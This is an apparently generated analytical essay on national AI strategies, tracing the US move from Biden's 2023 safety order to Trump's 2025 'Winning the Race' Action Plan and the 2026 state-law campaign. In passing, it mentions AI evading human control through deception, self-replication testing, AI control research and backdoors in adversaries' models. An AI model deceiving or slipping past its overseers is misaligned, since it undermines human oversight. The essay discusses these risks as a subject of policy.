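# National AI action plans after ChatGPT, 2023–2026: from trustworthiness to winning, sovereignty and infrastructure

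## National AI strategies and the language of risk up to 2024

A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for artificial intelligence, including which research to fund, which industries should adopt the technology, and which harms to prevent. An action plan adds tasks, each with an owner or a date. Governments use the two labels loosely; the British strategy of 2021, for instance, contains a list of dated actions. Neither kind of document is law by itself.

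National AI strategies are a recent genre. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) drew on a search of 205 states and covered 74 national strategies, including three from 2017 and 18 from 2019, the busiest year. The number fell to five in 2022 and rose to twelve in 2024. Many plans written from 2023 on contain less than earlier ones about ethics and "trustworthy AI", the older catchphrase for AI that is lawful, fair, transparent, robust and accountable. They contain more about winning a race, national control of the technology, and data centres. It is harder to tell what happened to the coverage of catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or comparable harm to society. The answer depends partly on how much the earlier plans discussed it.

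### Who writes a strategy, and what force it has

National AI strategies have no standard type of author. When the social scientists Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany in *Talking AI into Being*, they had to include the proceedings of a White House meeting with industry, a French expert report and a speech by President Emmanuel Macron. In Britain, the Office for AI, a government unit, published the *National AI Strategy* (2021) after the AI Council, an outside panel with members from industry, universities and the public sector, had called for one and gathered evidence for it.

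These documents differ in how binding they are as much as in who wrote them. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) and told every provincial government and ministry to "carefully implement" it. The council also ordered the creation of a new office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan, with annual assessments. These instructions make the plan close to a command, though much of its content is aspirational.

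Donald Trump's executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) bound federal agencies and gave the White House budget office 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI. Its closing clauses make it dependent on funding from Congress and give nobody a right to enforce it in court. A later president can also revoke such an order. In Britain, ministers grouped their planned actions into those for the next three months, the next six, and twelve months "and beyond", and promised that a detailed execution plan would follow.

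### Ethics and competition before ChatGPT

Rivalry was present in these documents from the start, so they do not show a decline from ethics into rivalry.

China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its national AI plan, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It wanted China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. By 2025, it aimed to have the first AI laws, ethical norms and a capacity for "AI security assessment and control". The plan also listed "robot alienation" among the problems for international study, which may refer to machines escaping human control.

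The European Commission also combined ethics with competition. In the Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018, it wanted Europe to lead the world in "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". In the accompanying communication, it said international competition was "fiercer than ever" and pointed to massive investment in the United States and China.

The first Trump administration used the vocabulary of trust, as the European Union did. Trump's 2019 executive order on AI has "leadership" in its title and warns about "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" in its first section, but its five principles also cover public trust, civil liberties and privacy. Nearly two years later, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020) set nine principles for civilian agencies, one of which requires a means of switching off systems that stray from their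 intended use.

The British strategy is the most interesting of the early ones on catastrophic risk. Its headline ambition was to make the country a "global AI superpower", and one of its three goals was the "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of AI governance in the world. But near the end, over a year before ChatGPT, ministers wrote that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine with broad, human-like ability whose aims do not match those of people. They promised to work with defence officials and leading researchers to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". This promise was the last of ten actions under the last of three headings, and the summary table listed it among the actions with the longest timescale.

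Ethics, then, was prominent but not dominant, and the later change is one of proportion. *Policy Convergence and Divergence* found that nearly every strategy adopted ethical use of AI as a principle, but that governments sharing this language did not produce equivalent policies. The study warns of "ethics washing", the use of ethical words as a substitute for ethical measures. If some of the early language had no measures behind it, its later removal mattered less than a word count would suggest.

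### How a plan can help make its own future

The words in a strategy may still matter, and Bareis and Katzenbach offer the best-known account of how. They treat a strategy as a hybrid of policy and discourse that allocates money, sets rules and describes a society worth having. They call that description a *sociotechnical imaginary*, a term Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim had applied in 2009 to nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) quotes a definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". An imaginary is thus a shared public picture of the future that a technology should bring, with enough institutional backing to guide what a state funds and regulates.

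According to Bareis and Katzenbach, leaders first present AI as a force already on its way. Macron said in 2018 that the revolution was happening now, not in fifty years. Leaders then point to international competition to present AI as necessary as well as inevitable. The German government, for example, warned in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow". Finally, they argue that someone has to lead because nobody knows quite what AI will bring. Bareis and Katzenbach note that this last claim is hard to reconcile with the first, since an unstoppable AI seems to leave little for a leader to shape.

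Up to this point the four governments told nearly the same story about AI, but they had different goals. Germany's was an ethical manufacturing economy, and France's was a humanist project. Trump's officials described free enterprise and national greatness, while the Chinese leadership described a society that the state could monitor and keep in order.

Governments then fund research centres, write rules and set up offices to match their vision of AI. People come to depend on the programme, and the politicians who announced it have a reputation to lose, so what began as an option becomes a promise and then a requirement. Bareis and Katzenbach call the strategies performative because of this process, and warn that it can end in "lock-in", where changing course has become too difficult.

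The passages they quote support this well as a description of rhetoric, but less well as a causal claim. They analysed the structure of the arguments and did not focus mainly on funding or regulation, so they did not trace spending from a plan to what it paid for. They also concede that implementation is contested at every stage and that governments fall. A country also seldom has just one picture of the future. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) recounts a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, in which respondents disagreed about what AI is and how far law can steer it. It seems safest to treat performativity as a hypothesis that needs to be tested against spending records.

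According to the theory, fear can serve the same purpose as hope, because a leader who describes a disaster can appear as the person who will prevent it. Both the appearance of a catastrophe warning in government documents and its later disappearance are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous officials privately think AI is.

### ChatGPT and the Bletchley Declaration

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Media coverage of AI then increased and became more negative. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examined 400 sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after it. The share that presented AI itself as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one annotator's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Concrete abuses such as fraud seem to account for the shift. A Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), found that the number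 of articles jumped from January 2023, much more steeply for short-term risks than for long-term ones. Most of the articles had no central argument about risk.

Warnings about the fate of humanity were thus the smaller part of the new attention, but they were conspicuous. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) cites the letter alongside press articles from 2023, including one in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that new AI tools threatened the survival of civilisation.

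The British government, at least, already knew of the idea before these articles appeared, but it then became a higher priority for governments. In the autumn of 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and days later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the governments attending agreed a joint text on 1 November.

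That text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), carries the names of 28 countries and the European Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, China, Japan, South Korea and India are all among them, which makes it a convenient baseline for what those governments wrote afterwards. (New Zealand joined in October 2024.)

The declaration's important fourth paragraph concerns "frontier" AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. They saw danger in both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying risks such as disinformation. The next sentence made the declaration famous: "There is potential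 for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

It is remarkable that China and the United States both agreed to this. Still, the declaration uses "catastrophic" only once and never uses "extinction", while the phrase "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" appears twice. The paragraph before the famous one lists concerns that any 2019 strategy could have included, among them fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight. The declaration added frontier risk to these older concerns without dropping them.

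The commitments are mild. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop policies that could differ with "national circumstances", support a research network and meet again in 2024. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and evaluation, but set no deadline or penalty.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made safety commitments and governments added innovation to the agenda. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats that addition as an early sign of the turn towards competition. It may have been, but there was an earlier sign at Bletchley, where the signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

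### How to read the plans that followed

Documents from different countries can be compared by the goal the government states, the risks it names, and what it undertakes to do about each risk. The last matters most, because a government can name a risk without committing to do anything about it.

The risks fall into four kinds, and the documents already described supply an example of each, or in the last case an absence.

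| Kind of risk | What it covers | Early official wording | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to rights | Discrimination, intrusion on privacy, decisions nobody answers for | US order of 2020: "privacy, civil rights, civil liberties" | Agencies list their AI uses and repair or retire those that break the principles |
| Misuse | People using AI to make weapons, attack computer systems or commit fraud | Bletchley, 2023: "intentional misuse" | Signatories encourage developers to disclose how they measure and limit harmful capabilities |
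| Loss of control | AI acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop | UK strategy of 2021: "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" | Office for AI coordinates an assessment of long-term risks |
| Extinction | AI ending humanity | Absent from the Bletchley Declaration | None |

These kinds of risk overlap. Misuse and loss of control are causes of harm, and either could be catastrophic, whereas extinction is a level of harm, the extreme case of catastrophic risk. Writers often treat extinction as part of existential risk, which also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Extinction has its own row because a government can refer to catastrophic harm without mentioning extinction, as the signatories did at Bletchley.

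The duties in the last column get weaker as the harm gets larger. American agencies had 120 days after completing their lists to plan a remedy for each noncompliant system, whereas the response to loss of control was a study. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, but it is worth looking for in later plans.

A strategy's wording can show what a government was willing to commit to in public and what it put first, but not why. Explaining why requires the drafting record, including consultation responses, earlier versions and drafters' recollections, which can show who asked for a phrase and when it was added. A match between a company's submission and the final text suggests that the company influenced it, though both may have used language already in circulation. Drafters' own interests can also affect how they remember events.

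Spending, staff and legal powers are better evidence of a government's priorities, provided one separates what it announced from what it did. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, notes that an announcement establishes a mandate, but it takes an evaluation to show how the announced measure operates. It adds that missing evidence leaves open whether a capacity exists. This caution is especially relevant to security risks because Trump's 2019 order, which also called for an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI, allowed officials to classify the entire plan.

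## The United States from the 2023 safety order to the 2025 AI Action Plan

On 30 October 2023, two days before governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, and that July his White House published an action plan titled "Winning the Race". The stated aim of American policy had changed from managing AI's risks to dominating the technology. Some of the work on weapons and cyberattacks carried over into the new plan, but it is less clear what happened to the concern about losing control of AI.

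### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave federal agencies eight principles, the first being that AI must be safe and secure. The rest concerned competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. Much of this was the familiar language of trustworthy AI, and discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare was among the main worries. Biden also had national ambitions, including easier visas for foreign AI specialists, so that "the companies and technologies of the future are made in America", and the promotion of safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

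The newer material concerned the most capable systems, which the order calls dual-use foundation models. Such a model has learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and works in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the national economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of how a model might do so:

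- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery of software flaws;
- by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The last example put loss of control into a legal definition that carried duties, whereas the British strategy of 2021 had promised only to study the problem.

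Biden based those duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was to require companies to report their plans for training such models, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to copy itself. In the interim, the rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

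The reporting rules required companies to share information, but not to run a particular test or wait for approval before releasing a model. Trump's officials later described the order as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", objecting as much to where it might have led as to what it required.

### Trump's order of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump issued an order that revoked Biden's order and many of his other actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explains a June 2026 order, describes this history and notes that some tasks in the newer order resemble those in Biden's.

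Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order takes up about two pages in the Federal Register (2025). Its policy section is a single sentence committing the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump mentioned only two faults in AI systems, "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas", and the word "safe" occurs once, in the title of the order he had just revoked.

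Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that obstructed the new policy, and to grant exemptions where they could not do so immediately. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on AI in government. The advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

Trump's 2019 AI order listed public trust, civil liberties and privacy among its principles, and none of them appears in his 2025 order, so one party undoing the other's work doesn't fully explain the change. But the 2025 order is weaker evidence of what the administration thinks about risk than the plan it called for, because the order is only two pages long and mostly assigns tasks.

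### Vance in Paris

Less than three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted the summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said near the start that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which had given the first summit its name. He later said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by power plants and chip factories.

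Vance said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner of other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool of censorship, and that it would create jobs by making workers more productive without replacing them.

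His case against safety rules was mostly about motive. He argued that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are very often those who already lead the market, so when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. The question is reasonable, because reporting and testing cost a small firm proportionately more than a large one. But a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, so knowing who benefits does not establish whether the danger is real.

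Vance did describe AI as dangerous in the hands of hostile states. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". When he set out his four points, he gave no similar warning or promise about the "unintended issues of control" in the Bletchley text.

Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology. The R Street Institute, a think tank that supports light regulation, praised him in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting "risk-averse" European rules in favour of innovation without prior permission. "Resets" may overstate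 the effect of one speech. Shivaram (2025), reporting for NPR, placed it in a series of summits that was already becoming less about safety, and governments had added innovation to the agenda in Seoul the year before.

### What the Action Plan proposes

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, with a line from Vance's Paris speech in its introduction. Three of Trump's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (national security). They wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win, as it won the space race. They argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

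The Plan has 23 pages of text under 30 headings, grouped into three "pillars" covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each heading is followed by a short argument and a list of "recommended policy actions". AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 actions and notes that the Plan is not itself an executive order, although Trump issued three orders on AI alongside it. Many actions have a lead agency, but none has a deadline or a budget. Biden, by contrast, had given his officials 90, 180 or 270 days for most of their safety tasks.

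#### Innovation and deregulation

The first group of actions is about removing rules. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and the budget office would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. Officials would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden, and try to change past settlements and orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

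The most disputed action concerns state AI laws. Shortly after the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, the White House recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related money, and limit funding where the state's rules might make that funding less effective. It added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive, though this leaves federal officials to judge which laws are prudent. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that the administration was using funding to get an effect similar to the failed moratorium. He thought the deterrent effect on states would depend on how broadly officials interpret "AI-related".

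Policy on open-weight models shows how far the emphasis had shifted from risk toward benefit. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and modify them. Biden had ordered a public consultation on the benefits and risks, including the risk that users would remove a model's safeguards. In the 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House praised open models for their value to startups, researchers and American influence and proposed a "supportive environment" for them, without mentioning any risks in that section.

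Other actions encouraged people to use AI. The White House wanted a "try-first" culture in industry, with regulatory sandboxes where companies could test tools under relaxed rules. Federal employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models would get access to them. The Defense Department would list tasks suitable for automation and move them permanently to AI once the automation worked. The Plan also called for retraining workers and setting up a research hub on AI's effects on employment. Sam Howell, also of CNAS, saw a change of emphasis from training people to build advanced models to training people to use them. Biden's interest in foreign talent was gone, and the Plan did not mention visas.

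#### Permits, power and chips

The infrastructure pillar begins with electricity. According to the White House, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and environmental permits make it "almost impossible" to build data centres fast enough. It proposes new exclusions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which would spare many data centre projects a full environmental review. It would also consider a nationwide water permit for data centres, reduce regulations under the clean air and water laws, and open federal land to data centres and their power stations. Companies would have to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of this infrastructure.

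The White House wanted to stop "premature" closures of power plants, get more electricity through existing lines, and quickly connect reliable sources to the grid, including new ones such as advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion. It promised to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. It also proposed new technical standards for data centres that could protect military and intelligence data from attacks by the most capable states.

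Janet Egan of CNAS found the focus on energy unsurprising. She cited an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that the American AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, which she compared to about 24 Hoover Dams. But she thought the administration was close to the limit of what it could do without Congress, because lawsuits can hold up large energy projects for years. Her colleague Emily Kilcrease warned that tariffs could create new barriers to building while the government removed old ones.

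#### Exports and export controls

Abroad, the administration wanted to sell AI technology to allies and deny it to adversaries. Groups of companies would propose "full-stack" export packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The Commerce Department would choose among the proposals, and federal trade and finance agencies would help close the deals. The White House argued that if America did not meet its allies' demand for AI, they would buy from its rivals and come to depend on them.

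The Plan proposes tighter controls on adversaries' access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Officials would explore location-verification features to check that chips have not ended up in forbidden countries. The Commerce Department would extend existing controls on major chipmaking systems to their component subsystems. Washington would press allies to adopt the same controls. If they exported the restricted goods instead, it could use tariffs or a rule that extends American export controls to some goods made abroad.

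Egan wrote that the approach differs from Biden's mainly in how it treats friendly countries. In January 2025 Biden's officials had proposed worldwide rules on access to AI computing power. The rules angered allies, and Trump later withdrew them. Chilukuri still saw a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud providers and feared that Washington would use that dependence against them.

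The White House complained that international bodies such as the United Nations and the G7 had produced too many "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American diplomats to argue for approaches that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". The plan omits Biden's idea of promoting safety principles with competitors.

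### A new meaning for "trustworthy"

The word "trustworthy", the catchphrase of the earlier strategies, appears once in the body of the Plan and once in a footnote, as part of the title of Biden's order. In the body, it comes at the end of an introductory paragraph on ideological bias. The White House wrote that AI systems must pursue "objective truth rather than social engineering agendas" when people ask them for facts, and that because such tools shape what Americans read and learn, they "must also be trustworthy". The Plan does not define the word separately, so readers have to infer its meaning from this discussion of political neutrality.

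Two of the recommended actions put this into practice. One would change federal purchasing guidelines so that the government contracts only with developers of frontier language models who ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". In the other, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a 2023 guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST was to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

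Biden had listed the framework among the steps his administration had taken to make AI consistent with equity and civil rights, and had ordered the Department of Homeland Security to build it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Trump's officials kept the framework but proposed to edit it. Their proposal to delete its references to misinformation fits with Vance's speech in Paris, where he objected to European rules against "so-called misinformation" as limits on what adults may read. But at Bletchley the United States had signed a text that named disinformation as a risk that frontier AI could amplify.

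The Plan keeps some of the older content in different words. Its passages on scientific data promise to respect civil liberties and privacy, and those on defence call for AI that is "secure and reliable". It also asks the Defense Department to keep refining its "Responsible AI" framework. But the Plan drops fairness. It never mentions discrimination, and the only bias it discusses is ideological.

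Civil servants will also find it hard to test models for ideological bias, as Caleb Withers of CNAS pointed out. People disagree about what counts as bias, and a capable model cannot avoid contested subjects. To advise on future weather trends, for example, it needs some grasp of climate science. Withers thought the words "top-down" were important because a model can pick up a political leaning from its training data without anyone choosing it. The government would need a credible way to distinguish such a leaning from deliberate steering by the developer.

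### Three dangers, two years later

Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model names particular dangers. The table shows where each one, or its nearest equivalent, appears in the Plan.

| Danger in the 2023 definition | Place in the 2025 Plan | Reason the White House gives for acting |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Evaluation of frontier models; biosecurity | Adversaries may soon have the same capabilities; AI could help malicious actors make pathogens |
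| Cyberattack | Evaluation of frontier models; protection of critical infrastructure | AI will become more useful for both attack and defence |
| Evasion of human control | No direct equivalent; the closest is research on interpretability, control and robustness | Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence |

#### Weapons and cyberattack

The 2025 AI Action Plan kept both misuse dangers from the 2023 order and added explosives, changing CBRN to CBRNE. The White House warned that leading AI models could soon create "novel national security risks" in these areas. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, and other agencies with relevant expertise to evaluate the models for these risks. It also called for those agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

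Part of the White House's reasoning was that American models are the most advanced, so the risks they present today are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. Testing an American model is therefore also a way to forecast foreign threats.

The largest change is that the Plan does not require AI companies to take part in evaluations or report anything. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make them report their test results. The 2025 evaluations cover the same subject, but take place "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

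The Plan is stricter on biology than the order it replaced. Laboratories can buy synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could order pieces of a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers can reduce this risk by screening the sequences ordered and checking who the customers are. Biden had ordered a screening framework and told agencies that fund life-sciences research to make its use a condition of their grants. An attestation from the supplier was one acceptable form of proof. The Plan would apply the condition to every institution that receives federal money for scientific research. It also calls for enforcement mechanisms in place of "voluntary attestation" and a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

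The requirement would not cover private buyers who lack federal funding, but it is still the best evidence that the administration had not simply dropped catastrophic risk. A synthetic pathogen is among the most plausible ways for a small group to kill a very large number of people, and the White House proposed firmer measures against this threat than Biden had, though in milder language.

#### Evasion of human control

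The 2025 AI Action Plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a short section on "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and robustness here means resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. According to the plan, the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, so they find its behaviour hard to predict. That makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake". Research breakthroughs would therefore let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

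Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would start a technology programme on interpretability, control systems and robustness. The next national plan for AI research would prioritise the same subjects. Several agencies would also organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

A researcher worried about loss of control would probably ask for much the same work. Such researchers usually use "AI control" to mean methods for preventing harm even from a system that is trying to get round its overseers, although the White House did not define the term. Biden wanted the research to address models that deceive the people in charge of them, while Trump's officials wanted it to address models that the armed forces cannot yet rely on. A programme with the second aim could produce excellent interpretability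 tools, but it would naturally be judged by how far it widened military use, so a finding that some system is too deceptive to deploy would look like a failure.

Biden's reporting rules covered tests of whether a model could replicate itself, but no action in the Plan calls for testing American models for self-replication, deception or escape from oversight. The Plan does direct officials to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. An agency that wanted to test American models could perhaps cite the introduction's broad promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", or CAISI's general task of evaluating national security risks, but neither passage would require it to run the tests.

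The vocabulary follows the same pattern. The Plan never uses "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction" or "loss of control", and "safety" appears only in "safety-critical". The word "alignment", which at Bletchley meant a match between AI and human intent, is used here in discussing Chinese Communist Party talking points, workforce spending and allies' export controls. The Plan does include biosecurity measures and an interpretability programme, but it does not name loss of control as a danger.

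### How people received the Plan

Several specialists welcomed the Plan's safety content. Withers, at CNAS, was pleased that the government would create demand for interpretable and controllable systems instead of waiting for industry to supply them. Egan praised a section of the infrastructure pillar under which agencies would cover AI failures in their emergency procedures. She compared AI to nuclear power, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress, and argued that public support for AI was already fragile. She also liked the plan to help companies protect their models from theft, but thought mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary.

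Anthropic took a similar position. Its statement is among dozens in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a press release issued the day after the plan was published. The company welcomed the parts on infrastructure, federal adoption and "safety testing", and said many of the recommendations reflected its own submission to the government. It looked forward to implementing them "while ensuring appropriate attention to catastrophic risks". No other statement in the release uses the word "catastrophic".

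The rest of the release lists organisations that welcomed the Plan, but a collection of praise doesn't show what people more widely thought of it. They include Meta, Amazon, Palantir, IBM and xAI, as well as oil, mining and data centre interests. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the difference between the two administrations "night and day". The National Mining Association read the passages on existing power plants as an acknowledgement that coal "is essential to U.S. AI leadership", although the Plan never mentions coal. A software alliance and an association of wholesalers each said, as Anthropic did, that the White House had adopted some of their recommendations.

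Kerr (2025) criticized the plan in the Guardian article *The real winners from Trump's 'AI action plan'*, naming technology companies as the winners. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) accused the administration of ignoring well-documented harms to people and the environment, and of using the plan's funding rules to revive parts of the failed moratorium.

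The broadest opposition came from more than 90 labour, consumer, civil rights and environmental groups, which launched a "People's AI Action Plan". In the announcement, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, charged that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan. The coalition made this charge before the Plan was published, so it was based on the industry's lobbying and the drafters' connections to Silicon Valley rather than the Plan's text. The companies' later statements give the charge some support, but companies did not all ask for the same things, and at least one had asked for safety testing. The public comments on the Plan provide separate evidence of what companies requested.

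The coalition's document was more a statement of aims than a rival programme. The coalition asked for "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all", and left specific policies to its member groups. Like Vance before it, the coalition suspected that large technology companies seek rules that suit themselves, but it concluded that governments should regulate more, while he wanted them to regulate less.

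The AI Now Institute announcement lists mostly harms to rights: employers using AI to cut labour costs, hospitals trying untested systems on patients, coercive uses in policing and immigration, and pollution from data centres. It contains no warning about AI-made weapons or systems that escape human control, so the coalition was not asking the White House to restore loss of human control, the one danger in Biden's definition that had since been dropped.

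## How frontier risk returned to American policy in 2026

For about ten months after the Action Plan, Trump's main addition to American AI policy was a campaign against state AI laws. Frontier models returned to the agenda in June 2026, when he signed an order about models that are unusually good at hacking. In September he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that also covers biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems when nobody intended them to. Neither document places legal obligations on companies.

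### The campaign against state laws

The Plan had proposed limiting AI-related funding for states with restrictive AI laws. Trump went much further in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation". His main complaint was that fifty sets of state rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups. He also objected that some states regulate business beyond their borders and that some laws push ideological bias into models. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results.

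A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits, money and federal regulators:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose part of their money from a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
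- Other agencies were to consider giving certain grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them while the grant lasted.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

The December order does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The word "safety" appears once, in "child safety protections". Trump uses the verb "threaten" only about state regulation, which he describes as a threat to innovation in one passage and to broadband projects in another.

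The order still matters for catastrophic risk because states can legislate on it when Washington does not. Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, most of those on data centre infrastructure, and those on a state government's own use of AI. The advisers could add other exemptions later, but the list does not include laws about dangerous frontier models. The Commerce Department might have a second objection to a state law that made developers publish their safety test results, because Trump also asked it to identify laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information.

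One provision directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models. This could in theory have restored something like Biden's reporting rules. But Trump did not say what companies would report, only that the standard would override conflicting state laws.

The proposal for Congress followed in March 2026. A June fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes it as a "comprehensive national legislative framework" on the most pressing policy topics in AI. The previous December, Trump had called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would also protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The White House also published a national cyber strategy in March, and frontier models returned to policy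 through cybersecurity.

### Mythos Preview and a postponed signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

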